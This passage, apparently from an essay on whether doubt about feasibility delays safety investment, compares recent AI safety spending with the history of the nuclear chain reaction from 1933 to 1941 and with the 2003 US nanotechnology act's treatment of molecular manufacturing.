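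Several possible causes came close together. Grace and colleagues list the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, two widely publicised letters on AI safety, and the beginnings of regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union, all before their October 2023 survey. The British funding came six months before that survey recorded earlier timelines, but researchers may have changed their minds long before they were asked. Because the figures are yearly at best, we cannot tell from the order of events which cause mattered most.

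Visible harm explains less of the early spending. The grants of 2015 to 2017 came before advanced AI had caused any disaster that could have prompted them, and the announcements of 2023 followed impressive new products. Visible harm does influence what researchers worry about. In the 2023 survey, 86% said AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Visible harm may therefore have increased spending on problems such as misinformation, but this series leaves out most of that spending.

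Total spending on AI has grown much faster than the safety workforce. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), US private investment in AI rose about 2.6 times, from $109.1 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in 2025. The number of safety staff took three years to grow by a similar factor. If each of the 1,100 safety staff in 2025 cost $500,000, including computing and overheads, the total would be $550 million, or about 0.2% of that investment. Some of the growth in safety work probably comes from the growth of the industry, because the largest AI companies employ safety teams. But the investors presumably believe that more powerful AI is feasible, and very little of their money goes to safety.

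OpenAI shows that safety spending can fall short even when a company believes a technology is feasible and says it is worried about it. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. It promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, while it was still trying to build AGI, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

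## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1941

Physicists in the 1930s argued about atomic energy much as people now argue about AI, and the atomic bomb settled their argument. Safety investment at the time could mean keeping results secret, keeping uranium away from Germany, or paying for experiments to find out whether a bomb was possible.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was at the centre of the argument, and the best-known account of it is his *Reminiscences* (1968), which his wife and another editor prepared from tapes recorded around 1960. By then the bomb had proved him right, and he had fallen out with Enrico Fermi, whose caution he was describing. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, recalls that the two men appeared not to be on speaking terms when she was a student in Chicago. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) draws on documents and other people's memories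 as well as Szilard's, and differs from his account in places.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold far more energy than any fuel, but they had no practical way to release it. In 1932 two members of Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge fired protons at lithium and split some of its atoms. By Rutherford's later figures, each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters used about six million times as much energy as they released.

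On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy was talking "moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote him as limiting this claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". That qualification is missing from Szilard's recollection of the remark and from the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report printed in New Zealand two days after the speech. But Szilard's editors quote a biography in which Rutherford doubts that anyone will ever control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

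The main evidence that Rutherford was more cautious in private is a conversation at a Royal Society event in about 1930. He told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on atomic nuclei might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it, but Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether the remark was a real hunch or idle chatter. The story appeared in a book in 1961 and depends on Hankey's memory. But in a private letter from 1922, Rutherford told a friend not to be alarmed, because if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet".

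His public statements are better evidence that he left room for doubt. In January 1936 he told an audience that neutrons, uncharged particles discovered in his laboratory four years earlier, opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. He seems to have been confident, correctly, that the known methods would fail, but less sure about methods nobody had found. There is no sign that this uncertainty led him to propose any precaution against atomic weapons beyond the word with Hankey.

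Scientists who expected atomic energy to work did not prepare for it either. The physicist Francis Aston told the British Association in 1922 that releasing it might be humanity's greatest achievement. He compared people who wanted to suppress the research to apelike ancestors complaining about cooked food. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions when he accepted a Nobel Prize in 1935. Both men believed the technology was feasible, but this did not lead them to call for secrecy, so disbelief can't be the only reason precautions were missing in the 1930s.

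### Szilard's patent and the missing £2,000

Szilard had left Germany in the spring of 1933 and read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he thought of an answer while crossing a street. If a neutron could split an atom and release two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms and release four, and so on. In a large enough mass of the right element, this *chain reaction* would sustain itself. Nobody would have to supply the energy for each collision, so Rutherford's objection would no longer apply.

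Badash and colleagues give a less tidy account, in which Szilard visited Rutherford with a different scheme that relied on the same kind of inefficient collisions Rutherford had been complaining about. Szilard told the physicist Edward Teller that he was "thrown out of Rutherford's office", which Badash and colleagues think may have turned his attention to neutrons. Szilard does not mention the visit in his own account of 1933. If their account is right, Rutherford rejected a bad proposal that day, but Szilard tried to persuade him again in later years and apparently failed.

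In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and in 1936 the British Admiralty took it over and made it secret. Szilard said he wanted to keep the idea secret because he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, and a British patent could stay secret only if it belonged to the government. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian says he thinks Szilard mainly hoped that officials would take an interest and pay for research. Katja Grace interviewed him while preparing a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The study came out in 2015. According to MIRI's *New report*, it concluded that Szilard's purpose is unclear, and that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

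Szilard also wanted to test all 92 known elements to see whether any could sustain a chain reaction, which he thought would cost £2,000. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Szilard then asked Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, for the money. Weizmann consulted another chemist, Michael Polanyi, who was in favour of the experiment. Szilard heard nothing more until late 1945, when Weizmann told him that he had tried to find the money and couldn't.

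This story is weak evidence that disbelief blocked a cheap precaution, though people tell it as an example of that. Weizmann took the idea seriously, his adviser supported it, and if any donors refused, nobody recorded why. Blackett's reaction is better evidence, because he thought the idea was too fantastic to attract support.

Doubt was also reasonable given what people knew in 1934. Wellerstein points out that the patent depended on a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which seemed promising only because of an error in the published mass of helium. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". Still, £2,000 was very little to pay for an answer, and even a small chance of success could have exceeded the break-even probability because so much was at stake.

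It is unclear whether the money would have produced an answer. Garwin (2001) suggests in *Enrico Fermi and Ethical Problems in Scientific Research* that physicists might have achieved a chain reaction years earlier if Szilard had started with uranium, the heaviest known element. But Fermi's team in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and misread the results for four years. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the atoms might be breaking up, but other scientists took little notice.

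By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up too, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. The uranium atoms were splitting in two, which physicists soon named *fission*. Szilard cabled London on 26 January 1939 to cancel his letter.

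### Fermi's 10%

Szilard was by then in New York, where Fermi had just joined Columbia University. Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if it released enough new neutrons, and nobody had yet checked whether it did. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility secret from Germany, and he asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi. Rabi reported that Fermi answered "Nuts!"

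Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi why he had dismissed the idea of a chain reaction. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. He said he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

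Rabi objected to treating a 10% chance of disaster as if it were nothing, though he did not dispute Fermi's figure. He was himself sceptical of atomic energy, and had told a newspaper in 1933 that he agreed with Rutherford. In Fermi's defence, the 10% was his estimate for a chain reaction, and a bomb would also require engineers to solve problems that looked enormous. If he gave them a one in ten chance of doing so, his probability for a bomb was only 1%. Secrecy also had a drawback, because physicists relied on one another's published results.

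Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's approach is the usual one for scientific claims, because a physicist who announces an effect that isn't there misleads everyone else. But missing a real effect can be the worse mistake when deciding whether to guard against a weapon. A physicist can follow both approaches by acting as though a bomb might be possible without publishing a claim that it is.

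The 10% figure comes from Szilard's memory of a conversation about twenty years earlier, and Byers also relies on Szilard's account of the dispute. Fermi's behaviour fits that account. He spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays, and he still had no interest in atomic bombs when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited him in the spring of 1941. But his doubt did not stop him from investigating. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and was already setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons.

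### The attempt to withhold publication

Szilard set up his own experiment with Walter Zinn. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent the radium, after wealthier friends had asked how sure he was that it would work. On 3 March 1939 he and Zinn found the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold them while they decided whether to publish.

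Szilard and Teller favored secrecy, and Fermi opposed it. In Szilard's version, Fermi gave way because he was outvoted. Badash and colleagues write that the new evidence helped to change his mind. If the evidence changed his mind, his earlier doubt had probably kept him from taking precautions. If he was outvoted, he may have objected to secrecy however likely he thought a chain reaction was. His later conduct supports Szilard's version. In the spring of 1940, when Szilard suggested keeping another measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd.

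The agreement to withhold results soon broke down. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February asking him not to publish, and physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark had agreed to hold back. But Joliot-Curie's team published on 18 March and again on 22 April, when they reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would be enough for a chain reaction. Szilard argued that the others should stay silent, since Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them or lose access to their results. Fermi disagreed, and the head of the Columbia department decided to publish. According to Szilard, the decision rested partly on Rabi's mistaken belief that the secret was out. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the work, but Szilard had told that physicist himself and sworn him to secrecy.

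Joliot-Curie had been predicting explosive chain reactions since 1935, so disbelief doesn't explain his refusal to withhold publication. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) thinks that Joliot-Curie and Fermi had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. Badash and colleagues add that the French team was much more interested in producing power than in bombs.

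The April paper had immediate effects. Within two days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and by 29 April officials in Berlin had met and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. In Britain, a minister asked other departments to buy up Belgian uranium on 26 April. Soviet physicists also began discussing a bomb. All of them took precautions or started military research because they had come to believe a chain reaction was feasible.

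Silence might not have delayed them for long, because the discovery of fission had made secrecy much harder as well as removing the doubt. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone had concentrated on the problem for more than five years before that.

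War broke out in September 1939, and by mid-1940 American physicists were withholding important results, including Fermi's disputed measurement and a paper on a possible new element, later named plutonium. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that two letters about its discovery did not appear until after the war. Wellerstein told Grace that the failed 1939 attempt at secrecy had still been useful, because it made physicists think about security and led to a paper-review system that the government later took over.

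It is hard to say how much this secrecy helped. The disputed measurement concerned graphite, which German scientists had wrongly rejected for use in reactors. Ord thinks withholding the measurement probably kept them from correcting the mistake. But Soviet scientists published an accurate figure in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, she concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

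### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

After the French papers, most remaining doubt was about whether anyone could build a bomb small and cheap enough to matter in the war. A bomb would need uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said separating enough of it would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory". In May of that year Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium.

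The British government's scientific advisers were also sceptical. Henry Tizard thought a bomb could not be made, and Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with him, had Winston Churchill pass the same advice to the Air Ministry. By early 1940 Britain was close to abandoning uranium research.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, then estimated that a bomb would need "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235, tens of thousands of times less than Perrin's figure. Their estimate was too low, but close enough to show that a bomb might be possible. They sent it to the government in a secret memorandum, and Britain set up the MAUD committee to investigate.

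When a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Frisch in early 1939, Frisch reasoned that it couldn't work because, if it could, no uranium deposits would be left in the ground. Rutherford had argued much the same in 1922. In June 1939 Peierls hesitated to publish a calculation about chain reactions because he didn't want to draw attention to the subject. He published it once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that separating uranium-235 was improbable. Less than a year later he thought a bomb was feasible and kept his work secret. This is the clearest example in this history of someone dropping a precaution because he judged a technology infeasible, although war broke out between the two decisions and would have made anyone more careful.

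The new estimate took more than a year to change American policy. In July 1941 the MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible and sent its findings to the United States, where officials had tended to think bombs would be too difficult. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant flew over to find out what had happened and persuaded several senior figures. Vannevar Bush, who directed much of the government's wartime research, took control of the work and sped it up. Ord calculates that the Americans spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the three before.

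The optimists made large mistakes too. The MAUD committee estimated that a plant to produce uranium-235 would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. Bohr later joked that the country had become a factory, as he had said it would have to, but the programme used about 0.4% of national output at its peak.

### What disbelief delayed

American research moved slowly in 1939 and 1940, partly because people doubted that a chain reaction was feasible. Szilard says that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940. Union Carbide's research director refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite, saying that he was a gambling man but would be gambling with the shareholders' money. An official like Briggs had more to fear from funding a project that failed than from overlooking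 a danger. When a group of physicists later met to advise the government, he told them he was dissolving the group because Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and a chain reaction proved impossible.

Other delays had different causes. The Navy was interested but said its rules prevented it from paying, and the head of Fermi's department didn't want to start anything in the summer. An Army colonel doubted that new weapons won wars, because he thought morale mattered more. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. The letter led to Briggs's committee and a grant of $6,000. Grace concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration, and Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed when the bomb was built.

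Most of this delay was in work on the weapon itself, so it counts as a delay in safety investment only if the American bomb is seen as a defence against a German one. Frisch and Peierls saw it that way, because they thought no shelter could protect people against such a weapon and the best reply was to threaten to use one in return. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

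Disbelief that an atomic bomb was feasible probably did more to delay thinking about what the weapon would do to the world. Badash and colleagues found little discussion of this in 1939, even though newspapers were openly discussing uranium bombs. Many physicists expected that the next generation would build the weapon, if anyone did. Fear of Hitler and the habit of leaving such questions to others also kept them quiet. Bohr did not present Roosevelt with a plan for avoiding an arms race with the Soviet Union until 1944, a year before the first bombs. If key officials generally accepted that a bomb was feasible by the time of the 1941 MAUD report, they had about four years' warning, and most of that time had passed when Bohr presented his plan.

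Disbelief that a bomb was feasible also slowed work on the bomb itself. In August 1945 Werner Heisenberg, who had led German uranium research, told fellow prisoners that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Garwin argues that Heisenberg could not have made this mistake if he had ever done the calculation properly. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first. If Weizmann had found the £2,000 and the search had succeeded, the world would have had more warning, but Hitler's government would have had the same warning and several years of peace in which to use it. Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the war, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima revealed that secret.

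## Molecular manufacturing and the American nanotechnology programme

Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system, so the scientists who doubted the idea may still be right, unlike the physicists who doubted the nuclear chain reaction. In 2003 the United States Congress was preparing to authorise billions of dollars for nanotechnology, and it had to decide whether to investigate if molecular manufacturing, Drexler's version of the technology, could work.

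### Machines that copy themselves

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines called assemblers that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that it bonded only there. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he expected assemblers to build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, give people something close to immortality, and make it possible to colonise the solar system (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

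A single assembler would be too slow to serve as a factory. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms per second would take about 1.6 billion years to build a one-gram object. The machines would first have to build copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours.

This doubling also made the idea frightening. Machines that could feed on ordinary matter might escape and keep copying themselves until they had consumed every living thing, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler warned in 1986 that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" were a basic threat to life on Earth. According to MIT Technology Review, he also warned that nanoweapons could cause mass destruction. He thought somebody was bound to develop the technology, so he urged people to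 work out in advance how to keep it safe. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in California to help them prepare.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took up the subject in an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". As Ball recalls in *Techno-pipe dreams*, Joy wanted to stop people developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Drexler also took the danger seriously, but he wanted the United States and its allies to develop the technology first. He argued that they had to research it vigorously because others might abuse it.

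A briefing paper for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology cited the essay when explaining why some people advised caution.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University who had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in the field. But in September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and Smalley thought a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all, and an atom might stick to a finger and be impossible to release.

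Drexler answered in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 with three further letters between the two men. He wrote that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Cells already do precise chemistry without gripping atoms one at a time, using enzymes to speed up reactions and ribosomes to build proteins. An assembler would move whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another.

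Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damage to them. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not build anything unstable in water, and that living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He said that any equally precise chemistry that worked without water had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it if he knew of one.

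Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together only where a reaction was wanted, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that, with the right ingredients, each device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer performs switching operations. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because simple pushing cannot guide the atoms along the complicated path they have to follow. He thought only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

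Smalley's argument about fingers applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His claim about water was also too strong, since an expert committee noted in 2006 that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But Drexler relied on calculations and comparisons with known chemistry. He had no experiment showing that his reactions would work, and Smalley was right to ask which ones would.

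Each man also accused the other of misleading the public. Drexler wrote that Smalley apparently feared that warnings about long-term dangers would "hinder funding of current research". He quoted Smalley as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the government's programme should go forward. Drexler predicted that false claims of impossibility would not calm the public and would expose researchers to a backlash. He also argued that the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had slowed American progress towards it.

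Smalley's last letter described a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help him show children that there would be no such robots. His concern for the children may explain why he ruled out assemblers so flatly, when his arguments showed at most that nobody knew how to build one. The letter does not show that he doubted them because of that concern.

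### How the feasibility study changed

The House of Representatives debated its nanotechnology bill in May 2003. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), called for the National Academy of Sciences to study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the academy was to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend research to achieve it. The bill also called for a separate study of "safe nanotechnology".

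The American Institute of Physics compared the House and Senate bills and found that the Senate wanted two new research centres where the House wanted studies. Negotiators then combined the bills. The journalist Howard Lovy reported in Nanobot's *Why won't we take that one small step?* (2003) that a Senate draft dated 30 October included a study of "molecular self-assembly" and another that covered self-replicating machines. Both studies remained in the compromise text that the Congressional Record (2003) printed on 18 November. The House passed the bill two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

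| | House bill, May 2003 | Compromise text, November 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Further work if feasible | Estimated date and research agenda | None |
| Deadline for the feasibility study | Three years after the act | June 2005 |
| Safety study covers self-replicating machines | Yes | Yes |
| Safety study covers the spread of molecular manufacturing | Yes | No |
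| Deadline for the safety study | Six years after the act | June 2005 |

In self-assembly, molecules drift in a fluid until matching ones meet and stick together. Biologists had made ribosomes assemble themselves in a test tube decades earlier, so nobody needed a study to show that it was feasible. Rawstern's *Self-Assembly* quotes the consultant Paul Holister, who compared such a study to one of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Holister and his colleague Tim Harper at first thought the wording was a mistake, but Foresight Institute's *Deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* records that they later decided it was deliberate.

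The safety study survived under the name "responsible development". The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* lists the topics Congress wanted the study to cover: self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, and the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence or develop AI. The compromise text also required the whole programme to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity". Congress had therefore stopped asking whether Drexler's machines were possible, but it still wanted to know whether they needed safety standards. It wanted the answer more than four years sooner than the House had wanted it.

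It is not known who wrote the new wording. The best evidence about who wanted it comes from Lovy's Semiconductor Digest column, *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). Nathan Tinker, an executive at the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told Lovy that in the autumn of 2003 its leaders had complained to Senator John McCain's staff about the House's feasibility study. McCain was one of the five senators who sponsored the compromise text. Lovy's *Spending power* (Nanobot, 2003) notes that the group also celebrated the absence of a study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing" in its newsletter. But The New Atlantis (2004) reports that the group's head, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. The self-assembly wording already existed on 30 October, and Lovy does not say whether the complaint came before that.

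Tinker's reasons were mainly commercial. He wanted the government to focus on technologies that could reach a market within about 15 years, and he doubted that anyone would learn anything new from a study costing perhaps $5 million. Modzelewski's reason was closer to disbelief. In the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he says that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

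Modzelewski was wrong about some members of Congress. The New Atlantis quotes Representative Michael Burgess, who looked forward to moving from miniaturisation to "an age of self-replication". In the May debate, Representative Brad Sherman said he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference. He praised the bill for letting people study a technology's effects on society before it was ready for practical research. He also thought the bill's safety standards would answer the fears raised by Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines, whether or not such a swarm was possible.

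### What the National Research Council found

The task went to a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute said in an interview in Rawstern's newsletter that she understood that the wording had confused the committee, which was checking the act's history to find out what Congress had meant. In its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee quickly concluded that people could make materials and devices by self-assembly, and already did. It then chose to examine the broader question of whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision.

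Self-assembly alone won't produce very complex products because it has no way to correct mistakes. If one part in 10,000 attaches wrongly and any error ruins the product, about 99% of products with 100 parts would work, but only about one in 22,000 with 100,000 parts would. Drexler's machines were supposed to avoid this by controlling where each part went.

The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. It concluded that no one could reliably predict the range of reactions molecular factories could perform, or their speed, error rates and energy efficiency. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers later built, and to current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

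Tinker had asked what anyone would know after a feasibility study, and the committee's conclusion that it was too early to tell partly supports his doubt. But the committee had held only a workshop on the subject, as part of a review of the whole nanotechnology programme. If molecular manufacturing could do $100 billion of damage, a $5 million study would pay for itself even with only a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing it.

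The committee recommended paying for experiments that could be linked to the theory. Around the end of 2009, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments the committee wanted. The physicist Richard Jones replied that researchers had done a lot of work on using microscope probes to carry out chemical reactions, and that the government's programme had no doubt paid for some of it. They disagreed partly about what counted as research into Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, since learning to make single reactions happen could be a first step towards an assembler even if the researchers had no intention of building one.

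### Fear for funding or sound doubt?

Drexler gave his explanation for the denial in the abstract of *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004). He credited the excitement about nanotechnology to the physicist Richard Feynman's vision of tiny machines that build with atom-by-atom control, which Drexler's own proposal drew on. He wrote that researchers from many fields had borrowed the vision's appeal by calling their unrelated work nanotechnology. In his account, they then feared that public concern about the vision's dangers would interfere with their funding, so their leaders tried to exclude it from the field. The kind of work that was attracting interest, such as the better lasers and targeted drug delivery described in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, did not need assemblers.

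Smalley fits this explanation fairly well. He had campaigned for the programme, he said publicly that frightening stories should not stop it, and he published his objections 17 months after Joy's essay. He also moved to a new objection each time Drexler answered one. But a sincere critic might also have changed objections in this way, because whether Smalley wrote about fingers, enzymes or complicated paths, he was asking how a machine could control so many atoms at once.

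The explanation fits Jones much less well. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines, he wrote that *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, contained no obvious errors and did not obviously break any physical laws. Someone trying to protect research money by discrediting Drexler would have had little reason to say so. Jones also took for granted that molecule-sized machines were possible, because cells are full of them.

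Jones doubted that engineers could shrink ordinary machinery to that size. Very small parts stick to one another because surface forces are strong at that scale, and heat keeps them constantly shaking. Cells have machinery that works under these conditions, but Drexler's gears and rods might not, especially at room temperature. Supporters also disagreed about how to begin. Drexler favoured starting with proteins and other soft materials, while his allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to go straight to diamond. Jones concluded that the technology would be much harder to build than its supporters thought, and called it highly implausible that anyone would have a working machine within a decade.

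Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who moved single atoms in his own research, raised more specific problems in the comments on that page. The atoms on a bare crystal surface tend to rearrange themselves, so a bonding site may not be where a machine's designer expected it. Diamond covered with hydrogen is one of the few materials that avoid this, and Moriarty expected similar problems in every other system engineers might try. He pointed out that 15 years after physicists at IBM first arranged single atoms, nobody had carried out any of the steps described in *Nanosystems*.

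Moriarty added that he knew of no group that was trying, which weakens the evidence. Experiments cannot succeed if nobody pays for them, so disbelief may have helped produce the lack of results that seemed to justify it. But Jones estimated that two-thirds to three-quarters of the world's nanotechnology research took place outside the United States, with an unusually large share in China, Korea and Japan. He said the American quarrel was irrelevant there. If American politics were the main obstacle, another country would probably have made more progress.

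Fear for funding therefore helps to explain how bluntly some people dismissed the idea, and commercial interests may have prevented a dedicated study of it. But there were also good scientific reasons for doubt, which even people who conceded much of Drexler's case accepted. Drexler had an interest in the outcome too, because he wanted the government to fund a large effort to build the technology, and the House's study would have recommended how to go about it. Dropping that study therefore removed a step towards both creating molecular manufacturing and preparing for it.

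The two sides often argued about different questions. Drexler complained to Lovy that when he said molecular manufacturing was possible, reporters took him to mean it was imminent, and critics then dismissed it as hype. Jones mostly disputed the timeline and the difficulty. Smalley disputed that assemblers could work at all, which is the only one of these objections that would make it pointless to prepare.

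### Nanoparticles

Nanotechnology also posed a danger that did not depend on whether assemblers were possible. Companies were already selling sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers that used very small particles, and nobody knew whether these were poisonous. In the May 2003 debate, Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said that some concerns seemed to belong to science fiction, but that the possible effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment were "very real issues".

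Representative Chris Bell told the House that only one comprehensive study had examined whether nanoparticles were toxic. Mice and rats in that study developed scar tissue in their lungs after exposure to carbon nanotubes, the material at the centre of Smalley's research. Bell said toxicity was not being studied because nobody had allocated money for it, and he proposed an amendment to name toxicological studies in the bill. The Bush administration opposed the amendment, as did the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, who thought the list of research topics should stay general. The compromise text mentions environmental concerns but not toxicology.

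It authorised these amounts for five agencies:

| Agency | 2005 ($ million) | 2005–2008 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 385.0 | 1,734.0 |
| Department of Energy | 317.0 | 1,459.0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 68.2 | 307.2 |
| NASA | 34.1 | 153.9 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| Total | 809.8 | 3,678.9 |

The Environmental Protection Agency's share of the authorised funding was about 0.7%. This is only a rough guide to safety spending, because an authorisation sets how much Congress may later provide, the agency could use its share for other work, and other agencies could pay for toxicity research. But disbelief cannot explain why the text set aside no money for toxicity, since everyone agreed that nanoparticles existed and animal tests had already given cause for concern.

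Nanoparticles still received more practical attention than self-replicating machines. The New Atlantis reported in 2004 that several health and safety studies of nanotechnology were under way. Nordmann's view that concern is a scarce resource supports this order of priority. Researchers could also expect to learn something from nanoparticle studies, since they can expose a mouse to a nanotube, whereas nobody knows how to build a self-replicating machine against which to test a defence.

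### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Several predicted dates for molecular manufacturing have passed without anyone building a factory of the kind Drexler described. The supporters whom Jones criticised in the mid-2000s thought a working machine was plausible within ten years. According to Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected in 2005 that "full molecular nanotechnology" would arrive by about 2025.

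The statistician Cosma Shalizi once believed in Drexler's vision of nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook that he updated in July 2026, he writes that molecular-scale technology exists and keeps improving, but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even people whom Drexler inspired ended up using methods closer to biology and ordinary chemistry. Shalizi does not blame this on stupidity or closed minds. He still thinks the idea was worth pursuing and that without it, nanotechnology would have come later or not at all.

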